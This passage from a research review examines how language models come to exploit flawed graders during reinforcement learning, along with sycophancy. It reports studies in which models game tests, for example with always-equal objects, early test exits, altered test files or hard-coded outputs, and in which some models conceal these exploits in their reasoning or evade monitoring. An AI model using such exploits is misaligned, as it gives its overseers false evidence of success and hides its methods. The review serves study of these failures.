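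Yao and colleagues help explain why studies disagree about where sycophancy begins. They tested 13 versions of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. A claim placed in the question already influenced every pretrained model, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. Post-training made models favour their original answers more strongly, so a claim could change fewer answers even when it influenced the models just as much.

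When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave in more often than its pretrained counterpart. Preference training was not always responsible, since in the Tülu 3 series the version trained only on example answers gave in most often, and preference training made giving in less frequent.

The pretrained models that Yang and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers much more often. The two studies tested different behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' study, users offered increasingly detailed objections, including arguments and citations, and the models wrote full answers instead of a single letter.

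Overoptimisation of a grader cannot explain sycophancy that a model showed before it was optimised against that grader. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, including text in which people defer to one another, and training on example answers can teach agreement in the same way. Human preferences may still have an indirect influence, because other language models already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers. Yang and colleagues could not measure that influence because the developers of those models have not published their full training recipes.

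## How does test exploitation develop during reinforcement learning?

A verifiable reward, such as passing a suite of tests, removes the preference for agreement or length that a reward model may learn from people. But the tests and the software that runs them can have loopholes, which a policy may come across during training.

### How a loophole differs from a misjudged answer

A reward model's score usually changes gradually with the answer, so a policy can gain a little reward by padding its answer and a little more by padding it further. A test either passes or fails, so a partial exploit gets no reward, but a complete one can get full reward every time.

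How far an exploit spreads depends on whether the flaw is in one problem's tests or in the software that runs all the tests. If the tests for one problem never use negative numbers, a program that mishandles negative numbers can pass them, but the same mistake doesn't help on other problems. A trick that makes the testing software report success works on every problem, so success on one problem can make the model more likely to use the trick on all the others.

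The training algorithm can also amplify a rare success. Most of the experiments below use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. An answer with reward r changes the policy in proportion to its *advantage*,

(r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the group has 16 answers. If eight pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is 3.9. Training therefore reinforces an exploit much more strongly on problems where honest attempts fail than on problems where many correct programs also pass. If all 16 answers fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem.

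### A coding model trained on leaky tests

Beigi and colleagues followed this process from start to finish in Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open coding model. They trained it with GRPO on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in a deliberately incomplete suite, and the software that ran the tests had three planted loopholes. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the test run early while signalling success, or supply a configuration file that interferes with the testing software. The model saw only the problem statements, not the tests or any description of the loopholes. A complete test suite that did not influence training provided the true score.

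The proxy pass rate rose to 0.86. The true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share of answers that were hacks approached 65%. An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the leaky tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

On a chart, this looks much like the curve of a policy overoptimised against a reward model, but the mechanism is different. The grader made the same errors throughout training, and none of them came from a trained network misjudging unfamiliar answers. Most of the damage came from techniques that an engineer could identify and block.

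Exploits explain only part of the decline. The true pass rate began to fall near step 100, but hacking became sustained only near step 164, when it had reached a quarter of answers in two consecutive evaluations. Between those steps, more and more programs passed the leaky tests but only some of the complete ones. These were real attempts with faults that the incomplete suite missed. Missing tests therefore probably explain much of the early decline and the planted loopholes much of the later decline, though this change is not visible from the true pass rate alone.

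### When does the model recognise an exploit?

Beigi and colleagues tested the three abilities that make up evaluator modelling at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model). They asked the model one question per ability about a fixed set of solutions, and two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the replies from 0 to 5. The average score for correctness assessment crossed the researchers' threshold near step 27, the average for prediction of the grader near step 47, and the average for exploit reasoning near step 103. All three crossings came before sustained hacking at step 164.

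The model produced exploits before it could explain them. In one sorting problem at step 40, it returned an object that equals anything and described this as a way to ensure that the result matched the target. At step 140, it submitted the same exploit but wrote that this did not solve the problem and the tests would accept it anyway. Across a fixed set of exploit answers, the share of the model's reasoning in which it called them correct solutions fell from 82% at step 40 to 53% at step 80 and 14% at step 200.

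A policy can therefore start using an exploit without recognising it as one, and later use it knowingly. At step 40, training was reinforcing a flaw that the policy did not appear to represent as a flaw. By step 140, the policy was submitting the same trick, but its behaviour looked adversarial in the looser sense. A count of exploits would not distinguish the two cases.

The first of the three onsets, correctness assessment, is weaker evidence than its name suggests, because its scoring guide rewards a clear and well-argued verdict whether or not it is right. A model that confidently called an exploit correct could score highly, which explains how this measure could cross its threshold at step 27 when most reasoning at step 40 still got the exploits wrong. The order of the three onsets may also partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, since giving an opinion on a program is easier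 than describing how it might deceive a grader.

The questions were also leading, because they stated that a grader might be limited and asked what such a grader would miss. A good reply therefore does not show that the model would have raised the point unprompted. The leading wording cannot explain the trend, because the questions and solutions were the same at every checkpoint. The share of exploit answers on which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions rose from about 0.15 in an honest model to 0.77. That combined score is also harder to reach by chance, since high marks for exploit reasoning require a specific mechanism.

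Relying on judge models is a smaller problem. The two judges agreed on 94% of labels, and human annotators agreed with them on 92% of 600 audited examples. The pass rates and hack rates come from running programs, so they do not depend on the judges.

The combined score also predicted later behaviour. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of answers were hacks, the hack rate 20 steps later was 37% if the score was high and 5% if it was low. Part of this difference may be because the high-scoring checkpoints were already closer to 5%. But checkpoints with a low score and a current hack rate of 15 to 30% reached only 25%, less than the 37% above, so the model's answers to the questions helped predict later hacking beyond what its current hack rate could.

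To test whether this recognition affects behaviour, Beigi and colleagues looked for directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to high scores on each question. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did. Coding accuracy on problems with no grader fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. This is the study's best evidence that a representation of the grader contributed to the exploits, but it is not conclusive. With the directions removed, the model also wrote fewer honest programs that passed the leaky tests and had more ordinary failures, so the directions evidently encode more than knowledge of exploits.

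### What happens when the grader changes

At about step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. They did not tell the copies about the change.

Researchers closed two loopholes and left one open in each of three copies of the model. After 60 more training steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49 to 61% of answers, depending on the exploit, and accounted for 85 to 91% of all hacks. The model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did.

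This looks like retargeting, but ordinary reinforcement could produce much of it. Suppose a tenth of the hacks at the switch already used the surviving exploit, so that it appeared in 4% of answers. Its odds would then have to double about every 11 to 13 steps to reach 49 to 61% in 60 steps. Hacking as a whole had just grown from 25% to 40% of answers in 16 steps, which is one doubling of the odds, so the surviving exploit would have spread only a little faster. The speed of the shift therefore doesn't distinguish retargeting from ordinary reinforcement, but the earlier rise in the model's explanations is evidence for retargeting.

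Another copy received the true score as its reward. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% of answers within 20 steps and later to 3%. The model's ability to recognize exploits hardly changed, and its combined score stayed above 0.7. After 80 steps the researchers restored the leaky tests, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps. Reaching that level had taken 164 steps in the original run.

The comparison with 164 steps exaggerates how much the model had retained, because the original run started with almost no exploits and the second started at 3%. Going from 3% to 25% takes about 3.4 doublings of the odds, or around 55 steps at the original run's pace of 16 steps per doubling. The higher starting rate therefore accounts for most of the difference. Exploits still returned more than twice as fast as the earlier pace would predict, so honest training had suppressed them without removing whatever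 made them easy to relearn.

Another copy of the model received random rewards. Its combined score fell back to about 0.15 within 70 steps, and few of its answers were hacks. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any consistent reward preserves the model's understanding of its grader, while an inconsistent reward lets that understanding decay. Random rewards might also have made the model's answers worse in general, which would lower the score even if the model still understood its grader.

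### Can reinforcement alone explain the timing?

If exploits take over when a model comes to understand its grader, a simulation without any such understanding should struggle to predict when that happens. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, built a simulation of this kind. It gives each training problem three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each step it samples answers and updates the probabilities by a rule of the form

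next state ∝ α × current state + β,

where α strengthens or weakens what the policy already does on that problem, and β carries over the influence of rewarded answers on other problems. Both depend on the answers just sampled.

The researchers trained two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems that had one of two loopholes. The model could either replace the tests with its own or hard-code the answers to example tests shown in the prompt. The researchers fitted the simulation to ten runs of the smaller model, then used it to predict the step at which half of the larger model's answers would be hacks. Across eight training setups not used to fit the simulation, its error in the median step was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup.

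This supports the earlier point that exploits can take over suddenly even if the policy has no model of the grader, but it does not prove that the policies lacked one. The simulation's α and β are fitted to real runs, so if understanding the grader made exploits spread faster, the coefficients would include that effect without identifying its cause.

Some of the patterns follow from simple reinforcement. Sampling more answers per problem made the takeover happen earlier, as one would expect if the policy first has to find the exploit by chance. An exploit that appears once in a thousand answers has a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16 answers and a 6.2% chance among 64. Presenting easy problems first also made the takeover happen earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct answers compete with the exploit. A higher rate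 of hacking before training was not reliably followed by an earlier takeover.

In the version with visible examples, ordinary wrong programs were fairly common among those that passed only the examples, and clear hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding eventually dominated. This is probably because copying expected outputs helps with every problem, while a mistaken algorithm helps with only one. This may also explain why Zhang found no learned exploitation under weak tests. The wrong programs there had little in common, so reinforcing one would not have made the others more likely.

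*From Rebound to Remedy* gives the models' understanding a larger role. Its models rewrote tests in two phases, and the paper suggests that their honest attempts in between indirectly taught them what a passing output looks like. The successful return to rewriting, from about step 25, could also have come from chance variation and reinforcement, and the timing fits both explanations.

### Exploits that models find without being told

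Beigi and colleagues planted the loopholes in their experiment, but the model had to find them. Other studies gave their models part of the answer in advance, so their results are weaker evidence of how models discover loopholes.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) made the test exploit easy to find. Models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once. The prompt contained a solution file and a test file, and the model could rewrite either one. The proxy reward was whether the solution passed the tests, including any the model had altered, and the true reward was whether the expression solved the original puzzle. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to exploit the tests. The other six got better at the puzzle.

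Most of the other models learned to cheat after Khalifa and colleagues trained them on examples from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers had asked o4-mini for ordinary solutions and kept those that passed the tests, but it occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, so about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples were hacks. Models trained on this mixture still almost never hacked at first, but during reinforcement learning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came to exploit the tests in over 96% of its answers. When the researchers removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the process, Qwen's hack rate stayed near zero. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, even when the examples included hacks.

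Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from o4-mini's examples both to exploit the tests and how to do it. It almost always disabled the check in the test file, as some of the examples did. A 3-billion-parameter model that found its exploit through reinforcement learning alone instead left the tests untouched and changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

The tendency also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, where the models saw up to three tests per task while others stayed hidden. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, hacks rose from 4% of passing solutions before any of this training to 41% after both stages. A language model judge identified the hacks, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial.

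The figure counts only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it could have risen because fewer honest solutions passed. But if the number of hacks had stayed constant, honest passing solutions would have had to fall by about 94%, so an increase in cheating is more plausible. The technique also changed, from altering files on the puzzle to copying expected outputs from the visible tests on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that the models learned a general disposition to exploit proxies. The models may have learned only to look for the answer in whatever tests the prompt contained, which would not require them to predict what a hidden grader overlooks.

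### What models learned from hints

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the best-known study of exploits in a company's own training environments. They trained models on coding tasks from the environments that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and told the models about the exploits beforehand. Some models read a description in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each task. Others trained on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and research papers, that described the exploits. Reinforcement learning then taught both groups to use them. The study's main concern was that the models then also began to misbehave in tasks unrelated to coding.

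The models in that study had therefore been told which tricks existed, but they had to find out for themselves that the tricks earned reward in these environments. The study is good evidence that reinforcement can make a model regularly use an exploit it already knows about, but poor evidence that a model would discover the exploit unaided.

Two later studies with open models help separate these steps. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, then studied how exploits pass from one agent to another. Both studies used competitive programming problems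 and the same three kinds of loophole as Beigi and colleagues.

| Knowledge of exploits before reinforcement learning | Golechha and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | All four models learned to exploit, at most settings | All four learned to exploit |
| Synthetic documents | Both Olmo models did; neither GPT-OSS model did | All four learned to exploit |
| Documents and prompt | All four learned to exploit | – |
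| Neither | – | Two models tested; they rarely passed even the leaky tests |

After training on the documents, Golechha and colleagues' models mentioned the specific exploits in 25 to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% before. But without hints, they almost never used the exploits until reinforcement learning began. The documents gave the policy a small chance of trying an exploit, and the reward then increased that chance.

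The bottom row seems to conflict with the results of Beigi and colleagues, whose model found all three exploits without help. One of the two models Hu and colleagues tested was the same size and from the same Qwen2.5-Coder series. The difference may lie in the reward. Hu and colleagues chose hard problems and rewarded only answers that passed every test, so in most groups every answer would have failed, leaving the policy nothing to learn from. Beigi and colleagues gave credit for each test passed, which let the policy keep learning long enough to find an exploit. If so, whether a policy discovers a loophole depends on the difficulty of the tasks and the form of the reward as well as on the policy's prior knowledge.

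Even when a policy discovers an exploit unaided, it may be partly recalling it from earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B multiple-choice questions about the three mechanisms, and it correctly identified them as reward hacks. Coding models are trained on a lot of text about software testing, so a policy may only need to try something described in that text.

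Forbidding the exploits did not prevent them. Hu and colleagues used prompts ranging from a request to exploit the tests to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do so. The prohibitions delayed exploitation and modestly reduced it, but nearly all the programs that passed were hacks under every prompt. Golechha and colleagues had also asked their models not to use the exploits described in the prompt.

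Prohibiting exploits changed what some models wrote in their reasoning. Under the most strictly worded prohibition, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B presented 61% of its exploits as legitimate, often describing them as a way to prevent reward hacking, and left another 37% out of its reasoning. After training, the model could still identify the same mechanisms as hacks when asked about them in general.

The models that learned from documents had no prohibition in their prompts, but many of them hid their exploits too. According to a language model judge, the two Qwen models omitted or disguised about 30% of their exploits in their reasoning, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B did so for nearly all of theirs. A human annotator who checked 150 of the larger Qwen model's exploits found that 24% were concealed, so the language model judge may overstate concealment somewhat. Golechha and colleagues found in two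 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that a stronger KL penalty left the hack rate about the same but made the reasoning less likely to mention the exploit.

These results limit how far the shift from blind to knowing exploitation generalises. Beigi and colleagues' model increasingly acknowledged that exploit answers were wrong, while Llama and Gemma wrote almost nothing about exploits they used all the time. They may have been following a habit without representing it, or training may have separated their reasoning from their answers. Written reasoning is not enough to tell which, and even changing the size of a KL penalty can alter how much of that reasoning survives.

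### Loopholes that nobody planted

Planted loopholes make exploits easy to count, but they may be easier to find or more rewarding than the flaws in ordinary training. For example, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a setup in which researchers made the test cases wrong, so a correct program would fail and only an exploit could earn the full reward. The system prompt also contained hints about the exploits. This design shows what happens when honest work no longer earns the full reward, but it provides little evidence of how often that situation arises in ordinary training.

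Some loopholes are accidental. Developers often build coding tasks by copying a public software project, resetting it to the state before a bug was fixed, and running hidden tests on the model's repair. *Coding or Cheating?* explains that an incomplete reset can leave the project's later history in the copy, including the real fix.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during a month-long freeze on changes in April 2026, the company flagged over 10% of the environments in its production training mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Because the figure covers all these problems, it doesn't measure the share of environments that models were exploiting. It may also exclude some flawed environments, since Anthropic says that some flaws escaped detection and that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings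 as false alarms.

Anthropic also trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had judged exploitable. In simulated tasks, the model would tamper with its own reward function and get around monitoring to cheat. The same model behaved less badly without this training. This suggests that exploitation can spread well beyond the original loopholes even when those loopholes were not designed for an experiment, though Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws and concentrated them far more than normal training would.

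In a normal training run in February 2026, Anthropic noticed that its model Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even in tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

The model's notes to a reviewer suggest that it had learned something about being graded, which is part of evaluator modelling. But if it had modelled its grader accurately, it would have written such notes only where a reviewer might read them. Anthropic attributes the notes to environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer, so they look more like a habit that was rewarded there and then spread to settings where it didn't fit.

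## Does exploitation grow with the model's capability?

Random grader errors should harm weak and strong policies about equally, but exploiting a loophole takes ability. So how the damage varies with capability is evidence about which kind of error caused it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors by training models on short Python problems. With probability p, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers to the same problem. This changes the sign of every advantage A in the group, so the expected advantage is

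(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p at 10%, training still pushes the policy in the right direction on average, at 80% of the usual strength. The best score on held-out problems fell from 0.905 to 0.900 for GLM4 9B, from 0.900 to 0.891 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.658 to 0.651 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was much weaker at the task, but its drop was between the other two. This supports the prediction only roughly, because the three models are similar in size and drops this small could be due to chance.

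Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. A language model's errors depend on the program, so a policy can learn to write programs that trigger them. Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the smaller grader may simply have made more mistakes.

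### Four meanings of capability

"Capability" can mean a model's number of parameters, the amount of reinforcement learning it has had, how much it reasons before answering, or how well it performs overall, and each could affect exploitation differently. A larger model may be able to write exploits that a smaller one cannot. More reinforcement learning gives a model more chances to find an exploit and repeat it. More reasoning may help it notice a loophole or recognize that using the loophole would be wrong. Overall performance reflects all of these, along with any training the developer used to discourage cheating.

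### Flawed rewards before language models

In the best-known early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks, not language models, in simulations of road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and measured a separate true reward for each. Larger networks earned less true reward in five of the nine cases. In four of those five, the true reward fell sharply at a particular network size, where the agent's behaviour also changed.

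In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp, while a model of human driving controlled the rest. The true reward favoured short commutes, but the proxy used average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so the highway traffic never slowed.

A hypothetical example shows why the proxy rewards this. Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 22 metres per second and take about 45 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed rises to 23.8 metres per second, but if the ramp car is stuck for ten minutes, the average commute also rises, to 67 seconds. The stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while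 each extra second of waiting adds to the average commute.

This is extremal Goodhart, because average speed is a good guide to commute time only while every car keeps moving. It is not evidence of adversarial Goodhart, because the agent had no concept of a grader to exploit. It received the positions and speeds of nearby cars and chose an acceleration, and its inputs did not describe the reward or the people who wrote it. A sharp threshold can appear just because a larger network can learn a strategy that a smaller one cannot.

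Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways, which did not always have the same effect as size. In the Atari game, one proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks trained on it did not earn a lower true reward, but longer training eventually reduced it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly constant.

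Greater capability can also help when the same skills raise the proxy and serve the true goal. Another Atari proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually flew better, so they survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, though some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. Since the researchers chose the nine rewards to be flawed, we can't use the five declines out of nine to estimate how often ordinary rewards fail.

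### More parameters

Beigi and colleagues repeated their coding experiment with Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, keeping the reward, loopholes and training budget the same. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of answers from the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% from the one with 7 billion and 65% from the one with 14 billion. The combined score for recognising exploits also rose, from 0.10 to 0.62 and then 0.78.

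A fairly steady increase would look much the same as the threshold-like pattern they describe. The step from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters covers more than two doublings in size, and the odds of a hack rose about 2.9-fold per doubling over that step, compared with 2.0-fold between 7 and 14 billion. The comparison stops at 14 billion parameters, although they also trained a 32-billion-parameter model.

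Part of the increase from 7 to 14 billion parameters may come from instruction tuning, because the comparison may use a base model at 7 billion and an instruction-tuned model at 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's combined score of 0.62 matches that of the base model in a separate comparison, where the instruction-tuned version scored 0.74. The figures for 14 billion parameters match the main experiment, which used an instruction-tuned model.

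A fixed training budget can also make a model that is slower to learn an exploit look less susceptible to it. Suppose the odds of an exploit double every 16 steps in two models, starting at 1 in 1,000 for the large model and 1 in 32,000 for the small one. After 160 steps, the exploit appears in about half of the large model's answers and 3% of the small model's. The small model would reach the same level 80 steps later.

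Small models can exploit a grader if the exploit is easy enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against language model judges. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The small model exploited one judge in all three runs. It exploited a second judge, the model from which the first was built, in one run. The first judge had also appeared more vulnerable in an audit before training.

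Model size made no visible difference to exploitation when policies learned to answer medical questions graded against lists of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. At every size, a stronger panel of judges rejected about 39% of the criteria newly credited by the grader at first, and this share rose by about 25 percentage points during training. Using a more accurate grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made a much larger difference. The share for the 7-billion-parameter policy then stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

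The types of error in the medical and science experiments also barely changed during training. The graders credited answers that met only part of a criterion, left a required point unstated or covered a related topic instead of the required one. Answers like these probably take little skill to write, which would explain why a larger policy had no advantage. Gao and colleagues also found that policy size made little difference to overoptimisation against a learned reward model.

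These results suggest that model size matters most when an exploit is hard to find or carry out. Beigi and colleagues' loopholes required knowledge of Python and its testing software, whereas giving a vague medical answer requires no such knowledge. The growth of exploitation with model size is evidence against purely random error, but it does not show that a policy models its grader.

Khalifa and colleagues also report that larger and coding-specialised models were more vulnerable under identical training. But the three models they compared on the standard programming tasks all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so that comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

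### More reinforcement learning

Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning keeps its size fixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model could score well through unintended behaviour. In one, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise an article that was missing, and the scoring program checked only the format, so an invented summary would pass.

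In all four pairs of open models tested, the version given further reinforcement learning for reasoning exploited the settings more often than the original, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The further reinforcement learning had included mathematics and coding problems, so the later models may have been repeating behavior that earned reward in training.

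Some of the increase reflects greater skill rather than a greater tendency to exploit. The earlier models made less progress in complex settings, such as the one with the missing article, so they sometimes never reached the point where they could cheat. The smallest increase, in the OLMo 3 pair, probably understates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the earlier OLMo model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained that way.

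*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) tested the effect of the reward more directly. Models had to infer a general rule from examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but a weak grader would also accept a list of the correct label for each train. GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which had been trained with verifiable rewards, sometimes gave such lists, while models without that training, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, did not. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning with the weak grader produced this shortcut, and using a grader that also checked equivalent versions of the problem eliminated it.

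*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports the largest gap between related models. Its tasks require several steps of work with files and code. All have honest solutions but also offer shortcuts, such as copying answers from a folder of grading data. DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6%) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0 to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

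DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman therefore treats the gap in their exploitation rates as evidence about the whole training process rather than reinforcement learning alone. The benchmark did not include their shared base model, so we also cannot tell how much reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's rate and how much fine-tuning lowered V3's.

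The size of the increase also depends heavily on the choice of sibling model and tasks. R1-Zero's exploitation rate was about 23 times V3's on Thaman's benchmark. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared V3 with DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model built from V3, and found an increase of only 56%.

### More reasoning

Comparing the same model at different amounts of reasoning avoids differences in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models this way. For the two Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, low effort allowed 2,480 tokens of reasoning and high effort allowed 16,000. All six models exploited the tasks more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

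The average combines opposite effects, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. In the sales-recording setting, more reasoning led the Claude models to exploit the task less, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to exploit it more. Across all settings, the Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning as with either amount of reasoning. More reasoning can therefore make a model reconsider an exploit as well as help it find one.

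### Stronger models overall

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in coding tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program could then pass only by breaking the instructions, so every pass counted as cheating. The more capable of the eight models they tested generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest, cheated on 54% of tasks in one version based on real software projects. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

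Thaman's results show a similar split between developers. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate rose from 0.9% for GPT-4o to 11.8% for o3, which also completed more tasks. Among Anthropic's, it fell from 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also more successful. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and no detected exploits. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success and exploitation works out to about 0.26, which is weak evidence of any relationship in such a small sample.

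More recent models also differ sharply. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a test that contradicted their task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in a combined 240 attempts, while GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 attempts. Such a large gap between strong models suggests that general capability alone does not determine exploitation. Training against cheating could explain the gap, but developers do not publish enough about their training to test this.

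Low exploitation rates on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19, more than any other model, but only 8 of those passes were free of cheating.

### Why comparisons between models can mislead

A stronger model can solve more of the same tasks honestly, so it usually has less need to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models and found that hack rates rose steadily with task difficulty for most of them. Thaman made tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts, which raised the median length of successful honest solutions from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Opus is too small to be reliable by itself.

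A fixed benchmark can make exploitation appear to fall with capability even if more capable models are no more honest. Suppose two models both cheat on 20% of the tasks they cannot solve honestly and never cheat otherwise. A model that can solve half the tasks honestly would cheat on 10% of all tasks, while one that can solve 90% would cheat on only 2%. A fairer comparison would choose tasks for each model so that their honest success rates are about the same.

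The opposite error can occur because weak models often fail when they try to cheat. If a study counts only successful exploits, the measured rate is the share of tasks on which a model attempts an exploit multiplied by the share of attempts that work. A weak model that tries to cheat on 40% of tasks and succeeds in 20% of those attempts has a rate of 8%. A strong model that tries on only 20% of tasks but succeeds in 90% of those attempts has a rate of 18%, so it would look more inclined to cheat even though it tried half as often.

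Studies can avoid this by counting attempts separately. *Every Model Cheats* found that models tried to cheat on an average of 33.0% of tasks, whether or not the attempt worked. It also found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of all passes, which is a separate measure of how much cheating distorts the models' scores.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that hack rates across models do not support a general conclusion about scale, because such comparisons do not separate scale from training, prompting, architecture and the choice of tasks. The term "reward hacking" also covers several mechanisms, from exploiting a learned reward to manipulating the software that runs a test, so combining their rates can be misleading. They describe the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero as suggestive evidence about one family of models, and want any ratio between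 hack rates reported alongside the rates themselves.

This objection is persuasive for comparisons between developers, where almost everything differs. It is less serious for experiments that train several sizes of one model with the same reward, but their results are mixed. Exploitation grew with size when Beigi and colleagues planted coding loopholes, but not when policies answered medical questions. Sycophancy does not rise consistently with size either. The evidence therefore supports an effect of size on some exploits, but not a general law.

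### Ability and tendency

A model's ability to exploit a grader and its tendency to do so can change separately. The clearest demonstration comes from Zhong and colleagues, who varied the instructions they gave GPT-5 and o3 for programming problems with contradictory tests. The loosest instructions told the models to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was flawed. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest instructions to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The instructions made no significant difference to performance on the original problems, so the models still had the same coding ability.

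Giving a model an alternative to cheating can also make it cheat less. On the harder software tasks, Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. How often a model cheats therefore depends partly on the task and its instructions.

Training can also separate a model's ability to recognise exploits from its tendency to use them. Beigi and colleagues compared models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 had the highest combined score for recognising exploits, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Its hack rate was 48%, within the base models' range of 45 to 50%. They suggest that safety training partly suppressed its use of exploits. Instruction tuning may instead have mainly made the model better at explaining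 exploits when asked, since its base version scored only 0.65 on the same questions.

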